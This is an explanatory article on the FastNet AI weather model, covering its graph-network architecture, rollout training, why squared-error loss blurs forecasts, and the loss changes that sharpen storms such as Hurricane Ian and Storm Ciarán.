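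The length of the step is a compromise. Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, explains that a shorter step gives the network simpler changes to learn, but a forecast then needs more steps. He chose six hours, the step later used in GraphCast, AIFS and FastNet. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It can forecast seven days ahead in seven steps, while FastNet needs 28, but its developers had to train four networks.

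### What FastNet borrows

Dunstan and colleagues credit Keisler's model with establishing many of the choices described above, including the three-part structure, rollout and forecasting the change. Keisler had adapted earlier work on simulating physical systems with graph neural networks. His mesh had links of only one length. FastNet's mesh of long and short links comes from GraphCast, as do its sixteen rounds. AIFS had already used reduced Gaussian grids, while Keisler and GraphCast used latitude-longitude ones.

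| | Keisler's model | GraphCast | AIFS (2024) | FastNet v1.0 (O96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 65,160 | 1,038,240 | 542,080 | 40,320 |
| Variables forecast at each point | 78 | 227 | 88 | 72 |
| Starting states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Points in the processor | 5,882 | 40,962 | 40,320 | 10,242 |
| Processor | 9 rounds, short links | 16 rounds, short and long links | 16 transformer layers | 16 rounds, short and long links |

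FastNet makes modest changes to the architecture. Each mesh point holds 768 features, compared with 512 in GraphCast and 256 in Keisler's model. FastNet also skips the five small networks that GraphCast uses to convert its grid, mesh and link data into features before passing messages. It goes straight from the input data to the mesh features, which the team found worked equally well. Its decoder joins messages together, whereas GraphCast's adds them.

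Dunstan and colleagues didn't invent more of FastNet's architecture because very different architectures now produce competitive forecasts. They argue that the training data, the way developers set up the learning task and the efficiency of the model may matter as much as the architecture. Results from Kossaifi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA support this. They built an ensemble model without an icosahedral mesh, using general-purpose transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It beat GenCast, a Google model which uses such a mesh, on most variables.

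But they also found that their forecasts were more stable when every part of the globe could exchange information with every other part, not just with its neighbours. GraphCast's test of the long links led to a similar conclusion. A model evidently needs some way to connect distant places quickly, and FastNet's mesh is one of several that work.

### What the Anemoi version changes

The October 2026 configuration, which Chappell and colleagues built with the Anemoi software, still has an encoder, a processor and a decoder, but all three are now graph transformers. These also pass information along links. The difference is in how a point combines what it receives. In v1 it adds up all the messages. A graph transformer first calculates a weight for each link, based on the states at both ends, and then takes a weighted average. In simplified form:

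new state of u = state of u + sum over neighbours v of (weight of v × information from v)

The weights add up to one. In a westerly wind over Ireland, for example, the network could give more weight to points over the Atlantic, then shift the weight elsewhere when the wind turns. A graph transformer has this weighting built in, but FastNet v1 can achieve something similar because ψ also depends on the states at both ends and can make an unimportant message small.

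In the new configuration, FastNet's processor still runs on an icosahedral mesh with links of several lengths, unlike the processor in AIFS. Lang and colleagues use graph transformers only for the AIFS encoder and decoder. The AIFS processor is an ordinary transformer that works on an O96 grid without explicit links, and each point draws on a window of nearby points along bands of latitude. ECMWF kept this arrangement in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes the same type of processor in a version that also forecasts ocean conditions.

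The other main change is the addition of a second encoder and decoder. One encoder-decoder pair handles the global ERA5 data and the other handles the Met Office's UK analyses. Each pair can have its own grid and variables, but both share a single mesh with extra points over the UK. One pass through the network therefore produces both a global and a UK forecast.

It isn't yet clear how much the graph transformers themselves improve the forecasts, because Chappell and colleagues compared three ways of training the same architecture but did not compare it with v1's message passing. Still, the Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute plan no further updates to the v1 code.

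## How is FastNet trained, and why do its forecasts blur?

Training sets the numbers used in the calculations that FastNet's architecture defines. The developers trained v1.0 in two stages, first on single six-hour steps and then on longer rollouts, minimising a weighted squared error in both. Minimising this error produces a low RMSE, but it also favours forecasts that smooth out whatever the network can't predict, so fronts and storms lose their shape as the lead time grows.

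### The loss function

A six-hour forecast on the O96 grid contains 2.9 million numbers, and training needs a single measure of how wrong they are. Daub and colleagues use a weighted mean squared error. For each of the 72 forecast variables, counting each pressure level separately, the program calculates

s × w × (forecast − ERA5 value)²

It then adds up the variables and averages over grid points, training examples and forecast steps.

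The factor s adjusts for some variables changing much more than others. It is one over the variance of the variable's six-hour change. Suppose the temperature typically changes by 2 K in six hours at one level and by 0.5 K at another. An error of 1 K then adds 1/2² = 0.25 to the loss at the first level and 1/0.5² = 4 at the second. With this scaling, a forecast of no change would score about 1 for every variable, before the other weight is applied.

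The factor w reflects how important the developers consider each variable. For the upper-air variables it is proportional to pressure, so an error at 1000 hPa, near the ground, counts 20 times as much as a scaled error of the same size at 50 hPa, about 20 km up. Each weight is the level's pressure divided by the sum of all 13 pressures, 6,025 hPa, which gives 0.166 at 1000 hPa, 0.083 at 500 hPa and 0.008 at 50 hPa. At the surface, the temperature at 2 m has a weight of 1.0, as much as the temperature at all 13 levels together, and the other six variables have 0.1 each.

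These weights are a matter of judgement, and other teams have chosen differently. The German weather service's AICON gives its lowest level only five times the weight of its highest. FastNet's weights may also explain why both releases trail the Global Model on geopotential at 500 hPa in the first few days. Dunstan and colleagues suspect that geopotential needs a larger weight, but they left testing this for later work.

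### Pre-training on single steps

In pre-training, the network learns from pairs of ERA5 states six hours apart. For v1.0, the team used about 61,000 such pairs from 1980 to 2021 and went through all of them 100 times.

Training the O96 version took 2.25 days on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. Each processor held a full copy of the network and worked on two examples at a time, and the program combined the results from all 16 examples into one update. Training made about 380,000 updates, or roughly two a second. The N320 version took 5.75 days on 24 processors, which is nearly eight times as much computing for a grid with 13 times as many points.

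| | O96 (104 km) | N320 (31 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 processors, 2.25 days | 24 processors, 5.75 days |
| Pre-training cost | 18 processor-days | 138 processor-days |
| Length of fine-tuning rollouts | 2 to 12 steps | 2 to 7 steps |
| Fine-tuning time | 76 hours | 47 hours (24 processors) |

Training the N320 version, including fine-tuning, took about 185 processor-days. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put the training of other AI models of GraphCast's size at about one processor-year on similar hardware, so FastNet needed relatively little computing even at its finer resolution.

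### Fine-tuning on longer rollouts

During pre-training the input is always an ERA5 state, so the network is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors. In a rollout, each prediction becomes input for the next step. The network can therefore be very accurate over single steps and still be inaccurate over forty.

Fine-tuning addresses this by including rollout in the training. In a three-step rollout from midnight, for example, the program compares the forecasts for 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 with ERA5 and averages the three losses. It then works out how each adjustable number in the network affected that average through all three steps. An adjustment that slightly improves the 06:00 forecast but makes the 18:00 forecast much worse now raises the average loss, so training no longer favours it.

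The team lengthened the rollouts one step at a time, with one pass through the data at each length. For O96, they used a learning rate 10,000 times lower than the peak in pre-training, so that small adjustments would refine the network without undoing what it had learned. Fine-tuning is slow because each example requires several forecasts in a row. Fine-tuning O96 out to twelve steps took 76 hours, compared with 54 for pre-training. It also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to keep intermediate results from every step. For N320, the team had to split the network's parameters across processors.

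Dunstan and colleagues trained the baseline for v1.1 somewhat longer, with 150 passes in pre-training and rollouts of up to twelve steps.

### The double penalty

Longer rollouts improve the scores partly by making the forecasts smoother. To see why smoothing improves the scores, suppose a gust of strength 10 will hit either point A or point B, with equal probability, while the other point stays calm. The table gives the total squared error at the two points for three possible forecasts.

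| Forecast at A and B | Error if the gust hits A | Error if it hits B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the sharp forecast puts the gust in the wrong place, it scores an error of 100 for the false alarm at A and another 100 for the missed gust at B. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It is large enough that forecasting no gust at all does just as well on average. The forecast of 5 at both points is always wrong, but it halves the expected error.

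The same holds for any uncertain quantity. The expected squared error of a forecast equals the variance of the possible outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their mean, so forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. But *WeatherBench 2* (2023) points out that in a system as complicated as the atmosphere, the mean of many possible states isn't itself a realistic state.

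The more predictable a feature is, the less smoothing reduces the expected error. If the gust has a 90% chance of hitting A, the best forecast is 9 at A and 1 at B, with an expected error of 18, compared with 20 for the sharp forecast. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, and everything becomes harder to predict at longer lead times. Blurring therefore affects small features most and gets worse as the forecast goes on.

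Subich and colleagues derive the best amount of smoothing. Let the true field vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast with a standard deviation of σ. If the correlation between them is ρ, then

expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The error is lowest when the forecast's variation relative to the real variation (σ) equals its correlation with the real weather (ρ). If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (σ = 1) has an error of 0.8, while one with 60% of the real variation (σ = 0.6) has an error of 0.64.

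The same calculation applies separately to each spatial scale, and a network trained on squared error behaves this way. Subich and colleagues trained a version of GraphCast on a 1° grid, close to FastNet's coarser one, and tracked its temperature forecasts at wavelengths of about 400 km. Throughout training, the strength of the forecasts' variation stayed close to their correlation with the truth. Extending the rollouts to twelve steps increased the smoothing at longer lead times.

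FastNet forecasts the westerly and southerly parts of the wind separately, which also favours speeds that are too low when the forecast direction is wrong. Suppose the true wind is 20 m/s and the forecast direction is 30° out. With the correct speed, the squared errors of the two parts add up to 107. With a forecast speed of 17.3 m/s, they add up to 100. Dunstan and colleagues note that physics-based forecasts can also get a lower RMSE when their winds are too weak.

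### How many steps are enough?

Daub and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affected FastNet's accuracy and blurring. They scored forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) at lead times from six hours to ten days, and repeated this as they lengthened the training rollouts.

Lengthening the rollout, up to about seven steps, lowered the error at long lead times. It also slightly raised the error at six hours, and beyond about five added steps the 24-hour forecasts got worse too, as expected when training no longer concentrates on a single step. The exception was the O96 version's first added step, which improved even the six-hour forecast, apparently because pre-training had stopped a little too soon.

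The team measured blurring with the power spectrum, which shows how much a field varies at each spatial scale. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 at scales from 200 to 2,000 km. The mismatch grew each time they lengthened the rollouts, slowly at first and then much faster beyond about nine steps. By that point, accuracy had stopped improving, as the 72-hour error had begun to rise and the errors at longer lead times had levelled off. The team chose the O96 version with seven-step (42-hour) rollouts for its main evaluation.

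It isn't obvious why training on longer rollouts should make a 72-hour forecast worse. A twelve-step rollout ends at 72 hours, so the training loss includes the error at that lead time. If training worked perfectly, it would blur the forecasts only as much as needed to minimise the error. Daub and colleagues suggest that the forecasts had become too blurred to be skilful, but also that the longest rollouts may have failed to train properly. The second seems more likely to be the underlying cause. Keisler's similar 1° model kept improving up to twelve steps, though it gained little after four, and the N320 version of FastNet was still improving when the team stopped at seven. Seven steps was best for the O96 version with this training schedule, but a different schedule might well change that number.

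The German weather service tested rollout training but left it out of its operational model. In *AICON*, Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning a 52 km version of the model on eight three-hour steps. In forecasts for June 2025, this version had a lower RMSE than the service's physics-based model for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But the team decided against rollout because the fine-tuning had weakened features smaller than 1,000 km, and they wanted to keep the detail in their 13 km training data. The operational version's scores against the physics-based model are more mixed. It does better on most surface variables in the first few days and worse on surface pressure after about day two. The two versions differ in grid and test period, so this doesn't show exactly how much accuracy the service gave up by leaving out rollout.

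FastNet's O96 version had less fine detail to lose, which makes the choice of seven rollout steps easier to defend. Its forecasts would still have blurred somewhat without rollout, because squared error favours smoothing whatever is unpredictable over a single step, and more is unpredictable over FastNet's six-hour step than over AICON's three-hour one.

### Why blurring matters

Blurring does little harm when a user needs an average over a large region, such as the average temperature used to estimate electricity demand. It matters much more for warnings, which depend on thresholds. Suppose gusts in the earlier example cause damage above a strength of 8. The sharp forecast leads to a warning in the right place half the time, while the forecast of 5 at both points never leads to a warning, even though damage is certain at one of them.

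According to the Met Office, AI models trained only to minimise average error blur features such as cold fronts and tightly wound storm centres. A front is a narrow boundary where temperature and wind change abruptly, and smoothing turns it into a broad, gradual transition. Smoothing also weakens a storm's strongest winds. Dunstan and colleagues used their squared-error baseline to forecast Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022, and found that the forecast storm lost structure and had winds that were much too weak. Over 2022 as a whole, the baseline matched ERA5's variation at the largest scales but had too little variation at wavelengths below about 4,000 km, and the shortfall grew with lead time.

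A finer grid doesn't prevent blurring. Subich and colleagues put the effective resolution of GraphCast, the scale below which it loses too much variation, at 1,250 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart. Chappell and colleagues trained one version of their 1.5 km UK configuration on squared error. It lost a modest amount of fine detail in temperature but much more in wind and rain, and it tended to spread weak rain over wide areas where radar showed concentrated bands.

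Blurring also makes it harder to compare models fairly. A physics-based model keeps producing sharp storms at long lead times, so it incurs the full double penalty whenever it puts one in the wrong place. An AI model can achieve a lower RMSE partly by smoothing its forecasts, even if it predicts the storm's position no more accurately.

### Ensembles and probabilistic training

An ensemble can show different possibilities in separate forecasts. In the gust example, half of the forecasts could show a gust of 10 at A and the other half a gust of 10 at B. Their average is still 5 at both points, but forecasters can see that each place has a 50% chance of damage. Long rollout training gives users something like the average without the separate forecasts. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) describes this training as making a model's forecasts behave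 like ensemble means.

Running a blurred model many times may not give reliable probabilities, because smoothing makes the forecasts in the ensemble too similar, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, tested this by combining forecasts that started at different times but described the same moment. GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on single forecasts, but the two did about equally well as ensembles. Further tests showed that training on several steps at once made the probabilities less reliable.

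Subich and colleagues argue that sharpness and reliable probabilities are separate problems. They cite an ensemble of 29 separately trained networks whose probabilities were reliable even though every individual forecast was too smooth. The Met Office similarly says that running a model many times doesn't guarantee a realistic structure in each forecast.

Probabilistic training deals with both problems by changing what the network has to minimise. The network receives random numbers as an extra input, so it can produce different forecasts from the same starting state. Training then scores a small group of forecasts together, often with a measure called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In the version that corrects for the size of the group, the score for two forecasts at one point is

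average distance from the truth − half the distance between the two forecasts

A lower score is better. Suppose each of the two forecasts puts the gust at A or B at random. At either point, their average distance from the truth is 5 and the average distance between them is also 5, so the expected score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If both forecasts predict 5 everywhere, they are still 5 away from the truth but don't differ from each other, so blurring, which did better under squared error, now gets a worse score of 5.

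ECMWF trained its operational ensemble, AIFS ENS, in this way. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the individual forecasts lack the smoothing of the deterministic AIFS and vary about as much as those of the physics-based model. In an earlier comparison in ECMWF's *Enter the ensembles*, a ten-day wind forecast from an AIFS ensemble with a 1° grid has more small-scale detail than the deterministic forecast, even though the deterministic grid is about four times finer. However, ECMWF warns that some windstorms are weaker than in its physics-based ensemble, and that the variables are probably less consistent with one another.

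The CRPS also has a weakness for local forecasting because it scores each point separately. In the gust example, a forecast could show gusts at both points or at neither without scoring worse, as long as each point had a gust half the time. In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries on the CRPS alone produced spatially incoherent maps. They fixed this by also applying the score to the strength and position of waves of different lengths in each map. The resulting model captured the location and structure of the strong winds in Storm Dave but underestimated the peak winds.

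Diffusion models, such as Google's GenCast, can also produce sharp ensembles. They refine random noise into a forecast. Nordhagen and colleagues estimate that each forecast typically takes 10 to 100 rounds of refinement, whereas a model trained on the CRPS needs one pass per time step. But training on the CRPS requires at least two forecasts for every example.

Dunstan and colleagues kept FastNet deterministic for simplicity and tried to reduce blurring by changing the loss function. They expect the same changes to work in a probabilistic model, where sharpening the forecasts might no longer make them less accurate.

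## How have its developers made the forecasts more realistic?

FastNet v1.1 has the same architecture and training data as a baseline model trained to minimise squared error, but a different loss function. Dunstan and colleagues made three changes to the loss, each to correct a fault common among AI weather models. They scored each spatial scale separately to reduce blurring, scored the slopes of the forecast fields to remove a honeycomb pattern, and scored wind speed separately from direction because the winds were too weak. With all three changes, the model's RMSE stays close to the baseline's. The new loss function favours realistic forecasts, but it doesn't make FastNet obey any physical law.

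### Scoring strength apart from position

Subich and colleagues, at Canada's environment department, devised the remedy for blurring, which Dunstan and colleagues call the modified spherical harmonic loss. A global map of one variable is a sum of standard wave patterns called spherical harmonics, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Each pattern has a wavenumber, k, roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth. The wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k, so waves are 4,000 km long at k = 10 and 400 km long at k = 100.

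At each wavenumber, the program calculates the power of the forecast and of ERA5 by adding up the squared strengths of all the patterns. The powers at all the wavenumbers make up the power spectrum. The square root of the power at each wavenumber is the amplitude, which measures how strong the waves are at that scale.

The program also calculates the coherence, which works like a correlation. It is 1 if the crests and troughs of the forecast line up perfectly with the real ones and 0 if they are unrelated. A forecast that puts a storm of the right size and strength in the wrong place therefore has the right power but low coherence.

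Let a be the forecast's amplitude at some wavenumber, b the amplitude in ERA5 and C the coherence. The squared error at that wavenumber is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − C)

The first part penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But the second part also contains a, so whenever the coherence is below 1, the network can reduce it by making its waves weaker. Subich and colleagues remove this incentive by replacing ab with the larger of a² and b²:

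(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − C)

Weakening the waves below their real amplitude now leaves the second part unchanged and increases the first. Suppose the true amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.5:

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast has half the real amplitude, while the modified loss is lowest at full amplitude. Predicting the position more accurately still reduces the modified loss, which falls from 1.0 to 0.4 at full amplitude if the coherence rises to 0.8. The two losses are almost the same for a nearly perfect forecast, and both are zero only when the forecast matches ERA5 exactly.

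Subich and colleagues tested the loss by fine-tuning GraphCast for about 26 processor-days. They report that this improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different faults. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real power at wavelengths of 1,250 km. Fine-tuning fixed this, but in longer forecasts the model then had too much power at wavelengths below about 160 km, which means that noise had replaced some of the missing detail.

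Training on long rollouts helped limit this noise. When Subich and colleagues stopped after single-step fine-tuning, the excess power began at about 450 km and the longer forecasts were less coherent with the real weather at every scale. Long rollouts make forecasts blurrier when the training loss is squared error, but with the modified loss they caused only slight smoothing, at intermediate scales.

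### From GraphCast to FastNet

The FastNet team trained the model on squared error first, then fine-tuned it with the modified loss as a last stage. In the squared-error stage, they made roughly five passes through the data on single six-hour steps, then about one pass each on rollouts of two, four, eight and twelve steps. The Met Office and Alan Turing Institute's model card for the released network lists seven-step rollouts for this stage instead of the paper's twelve.

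The software the team used to calculate spherical harmonics needs a regular latitude-longitude grid, so during training the program converts every forecast and every ERA5 state from the O96 grid to a 1° grid. The team calculated the conversion weights in advance, which reduces each conversion to one matrix multiplication.

The team also had to decide how much each scale should count. Between wavelengths of about 5,000 and 1,000 km, power falls roughly with the cube of the wavenumber, so waves five times shorter have 125 times less power, and a network could lose them with almost no effect on its score. The team therefore added a weight that rises with the wavenumber to the power of about 1.7. Where it applies, this weight is some 16 times larger for the shorter waves, which cuts the imbalance from a factor of 125 to about 8, so the large scales still count most. Another weight balances the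 variables, because without it humidity and the southerly wind would count too much and temperature and geopotential too little.

After this stage, FastNet's variation was much closer to ERA5's at wavelengths between about 4,000 and 400 km, and it depended less on lead time. The RMSE rose by only a few percent, because most of the variation in fields such as pressure is at large scales, where forecasts are much more coherent and the two losses are lowest at nearly the same amplitude. The increase is larger in the table above, where full amplitude raises the squared error by a third, because the table describes a scale at which the forecast is only half coherent.

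The modified loss did not remove an upturn in power near k = 100, which appeared in both versions of FastNet but not in ERA5, and which grew with lead time. The upturn even improved one of the team's scores, which compares forecast and ERA5 spectra on a logarithmic scale so that small features count. For temperature and humidity, this score got better at longer lead times because the spurious power offset some of the power lost to blurring. When the team left out wavenumbers above 50, the spectra got worse with lead time, as expected, and the modified loss kept its advantage. A realistic amount of power at a given scale therefore does not show that the features at that scale are real.

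### Hurricane Ian and other strong winds

Dunstan and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without the modified loss for Hurricane Ian at 18:00 UTC on 28 September 2022, when the storm was near its peak and reaching south-western Florida. At longer lead times, the modified version kept more of the storm's structure than the blurred baseline. Its peak winds at 850 hPa were also more accurate at lead times of about five days or more.

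Both versions left the pressure at the centre too high. The team thinks the coarse grid is the likely cause, and points 104 km apart do seem too widely spaced to capture the core of a hurricane. ERA5 itself tends to underestimate the peak intensity of tropical cyclones, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, which describes a test of two other AI models on about 200 of these storms. Even a forecast that matched ERA5 would therefore have shown Ian as weaker than it was.

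Results from GraphCast suggest that the improvement isn't limited to one hurricane. Subich and colleagues examined tropical cyclones in forecasts that started between 20 June and 19 September 2022. The original GraphCast made the storms too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times, while the fine-tuned version kept them about as intense as in the analyses it started from. Both versions predicted the storms' positions equally well. This makes sense because hurricanes are steered by wind patterns thousands of kilometres across, which blurring affects much less than the storm itself.

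Dunstan and colleagues also tested FastNet on cases other than Ian, using those in 2022 in which ERA5's wind at 850 hPa exceeded 30 m/s, the strongest 0.5% of the year. They compared the two versions' errors in wind and sea-level pressure at a lead time of 72 hours. The versions did about equally well overall, and both tended to forecast winds that were too weak.

The modified loss mainly changed which errors in pressure and wind occurred together. The baseline more often forecast pressure that was too low with wind that was too weak, an odd combination because deeper storms usually have stronger winds. With the modified loss, FastNet more often forecast pressure that was too high with wind that was too weak, which is consistent with a weaker storm. It also forecast strong winds more often, and sometimes made them too strong.

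This is a modest gain. If the forecast puts a storm's central pressure too high, a forecaster would still underestimate the storm, even if the predicted winds match that pressure. The test is also indirect, because wind depends on how steeply pressure changes from place to place, not on how low it is at one point.

### Removing the honeycomb

The upturn in power near k = 100 comes from FastNet's mesh. At that wavenumber, each crest and trough is about 200 km across, close to the spacing of the mesh points. The modified loss did not reduce the upturn, so Dunstan and colleagues concluded that the architecture probably caused it. On maps, the upturn appears as a honeycomb whose cells line up with the mesh.

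The honeycomb is hard to see in a map of pressure or geopotential, but it stands out in the geostrophic wind. Air tends to move from high to low pressure, and the Earth's rotation deflects it. When the two effects balance, the air flows along the lines of equal pressure, and meteorologists call this idealised flow the geostrophic wind. Its speed is

slope of the geopotential / f, where f = 2 × (Earth's rate of rotation) × sin(latitude)

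At 50° north, the Coriolis parameter f is about 0.00011 per second. If a surface of equal pressure drops by 100 m over 500 km, the geostrophic wind is about 18 m/s. A flaw in the forecast that adds 10 m to the height difference between two points 100 km apart would barely show on a map of heights, but it would change the geostrophic wind between them by about 9 m/s. A faint honeycomb pattern in the heights would therefore cause large errors when meteorologists calculate slopes from the forecast, as they often do.

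The team changed the training loss to compare slopes as well as values. The program calculates how steeply each forecast field changes from west to east and from south to north, does the same for ERA5, and adds the differences to the loss. The network still outputs only its usual 72 variables. If two ripples have the same height but one has a tenth of the wavelength, it is ten times steeper, so a fine honeycomb pattern that hardly affects the ordinary squared error now adds much more to the loss.

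West-to-east slopes are easy to calculate on FastNet's grid because neighbouring points share a line of latitude. Points on adjacent lines don't align from south to north, so the team worked out weights for each point in advance. The extra calculation barely affects training speed and increases memory use by about 1%.

The team included the slopes from the start of pre-training, which removed the honeycomb pattern best and limited the harm to RMSE. When they added the slopes only in fine-tuning, RMSE quickly got worse, and the honeycomb began to fade only after fine-tuning had run for about 30% as long as pre-training. This suggests that a network can't easily unlearn the honeycomb once it has learned to produce it.

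### Storm Ciarán

Dunstan and colleagues tested the change on Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in early November 2023 and killed at least 16 people. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues had already tested four AI models on the storm, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2024). The storm's central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours, and the AI models forecast its lowest pressure to within 3 hPa about two days ahead. But the strongest winds they forecast at a height of 10 m were only 25–26 m/s, compared with 30 m/s in ERA5 and 34 m/s in ECMWF's finer analysis.

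Physics-based forecasts from the ERA5 system did not have this shortfall, so ERA5's coarse resolution can't explain it. Charlton-Perez and colleagues also note that economic losses are often assumed to rise with the cube of the gust speed above a threshold, so a small error in wind speed can lead to a large error in the expected damage.

The FastNet test examined the geostrophic wind at 850 hPa at midnight UTC on 2 November. In the baseline's forecasts, the honeycomb was visible 24 hours ahead and became clearer at 72 and 120 hours, when the pressure contours also looked jagged. In forecasts from the version trained on slopes, the honeycomb was absent even at 120 hours and the contours were smooth. The upturn in the power spectrum almost disappeared for most variables, although a little remained in geopotential.

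However, at 120 hours the version trained on slopes put the storm's centre well to the west of its real position. A misplaced storm incurs the double penalty, and one storm isn't enough to tell whether the new loss caused the displacement. But the version's RMSE over the whole of 2022 was also higher than the baseline's, so scoring the slopes did increase errors more generally. Dunstan and colleagues note that scoring slopes gives small scales more influence, which may upset the balance of weights they had chosen for the rest of the loss.

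A test on one storm mainly shows that the honeycomb exists and that the remedy can remove it. Forecast skill is harder to judge from a single storm. *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models* (Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on the six most damaging UK windstorms of the 2023/24 winter, including Ciarán, and found no clear best or worst model. The models usually did well when large airstreams caused the strongest winds, and underestimated those winds when smaller features caused them. FastNet's forecasts of Ciarán are therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast a different kind of storm.

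The honeycomb pattern seen in v1 also appeared in the UK configuration. When Chappell and colleagues trained that configuration on squared error, they found excess power at wavelengths related to the mesh, most clearly in rainfall. The configuration uses graph transformers but still has a mesh, so changing the type of network did not solve the problem.

### Scoring wind speed directly

When a forecast has the wrong wind direction, squared error penalises it less if the predicted wind is weak. The third change removes this advantage. The team changed only what the loss compares and left the network's inputs and outputs the same.

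The program now calculates each wind's speed, then divides both parts of the wind by that speed to describe its direction. A wind with a westerly part of 12 m/s and a southerly part of 16 m/s has a speed of 20 m/s and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). Describing the direction as an angle would make training less stable, because the formulas for angles have jumps.

In the earlier example of a 20 m/s wind with a forecast direction 30° out, the old loss was lowest at a forecast speed of 17.3 m/s. In the new loss, the squared error in direction is about 0.27 at any speed. The squared error in speed is zero at 20 m/s and about 7 at 17.3 m/s, so forecasting a weaker wind increases the loss.

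The team added wind speed at 13 pressure levels and at 10 m to the loss, giving it 14 more variables. They weighted each of these five times as heavily as the corresponding wind component, because in many dangerous windstorms the speed matters more than the exact direction.

In six-hour forecasts of the 10 m wind for 2022, the change brought the spread of speeds closer to ERA5's. The baseline had forecast nearly calm conditions too often. The new version did so less often and forecast more strong winds, so its speeds were still too low on average, but by less. It still forecast the very strongest winds too rarely. The same loss function is unlikely to fix this completely, because extreme winds make up a tiny part of the training data and a network can lower its average error more by improving its forecasts of ordinary winds.

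Forecasts of wind direction improved in light winds and got worse in strong ones, which the team attributes to prioritising wind speed. The new measure of direction probably contributes too, because it counts a 10° error the same at 30 m/s as at 5 m/s, while the old loss counted it 36 times as much. At 72 hours, the relative errors in both speed and direction were generally smaller than the baseline's at every level of the atmosphere.

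Whether less accurate forecasts of wind direction in strong winds are an acceptable trade-off depends on the user. They may matter little to someone deciding whether to close a bridge, but more to someone running a harbour that is sheltered from the west and open to the south.

### What the combined model keeps

Dunstan and colleagues combined all three changes in v1.1. The honeycomb pattern remained largely absent from its forecasts of Ciarán, even after fine-tuning with the modified spherical harmonic loss. In six-hour forecasts, v1.1 represented the speed and direction of the 10 m wind better than the baseline did, particularly in strong winds, so the poorer forecasts of direction seen with the wind change alone may not carry over to the combined model.

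The modified loss and the slopes each raised RMSE slightly when the team tested them alone. With both changes, FastNet's RMSE was about the same as the squared-error baseline's, and its power spectra were much more realistic.

The team initially thought that many different settings of the network might give nearly the same squared error, in which case further training could choose a more realistic one without losing accuracy. They also considered that a trade-off between realism and RMSE might be unavoidable. The answer seems to depend on the fault. Blurring lowers the squared error whenever a feature is unpredictable, so removing it has to raise that error. A honeycomb pattern is an error by any measure, so a network can in principle lose it and become more accurate. The extra RMSE from scoring slopes may come from how the team balanced large and small scales, which the later fine-tuning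 could partly correct.

The combined model, v1.1, has been tested in fewer ways than its parts. The 2025 paper tests it on RMSE, on the geostrophic wind in Ciarán and on six-hour winds. The results for Ian and for winds above 30 m/s come from a version with only the modified spherical harmonic loss. The Met Office's July 2026 announcement lists higher and more accurate peak winds among the findings from Ian and Ciarán, but in the 2025 paper only the Ian test compares forecast peak winds with ERA5's. The Ciarán test uses winds calculated from the pressure pattern, and its main finding is that the honeycomb pattern is gone.

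### Does this put physics into FastNet?

The same announcement says that FastNet tackles blurring by "incorporating physical principles to guide the model during training", and the Met Office's project page uses similar words. Hosking goes further and speaks of "embedding physics within machine learning". These descriptions are only loosely accurate.

The developers used their knowledge of physics to decide which errors should count. They knew that the atmosphere has a characteristic amount of variation at each scale, that slopes in pressure drive the wind, and that a honeycomb pattern in the wind can't be real. But every term in the loss compares the forecast with ERA5, and none checks it against an equation. For instance, the loss compares the forecast wind and the slope of the forecast geopotential separately with ERA5, but never checks whether the two fit each other.

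The loss also applies only during training, so nothing stops FastNet from creating or losing air, moisture or energy from one step of a forecast to the next. It may have learned to avoid this, because the weather in ERA5 comes from a physics-based model and mostly conserves these quantities, but this learned tendency could fail in unusual conditions. Dunstan and colleagues describe their method more accurately in the paper's conclusion, as a way of incorporating "expert domain knowledge".

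Some developers build physical rules into AI models. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* describes schemes that conserve dry air, moisture and energy over the whole globe, and reports tests of them with an AI model called FuXi. ECMWF's updated AIFS has output layers that make negative rainfall impossible. Such rules hold in every forecast, however unusual the weather, whereas a loss function can only make violations less likely. But they don't guarantee an accurate forecast, which could conserve the total amount of air and still put a storm in the wrong country.

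Not every relationship that meteorologists use should be enforced. Geostrophic balance, for example, is an approximation, and real winds depart from it, especially near the centre of a storm. A realistic model should depart from balance about as much as the real atmosphere does, and in the same places.

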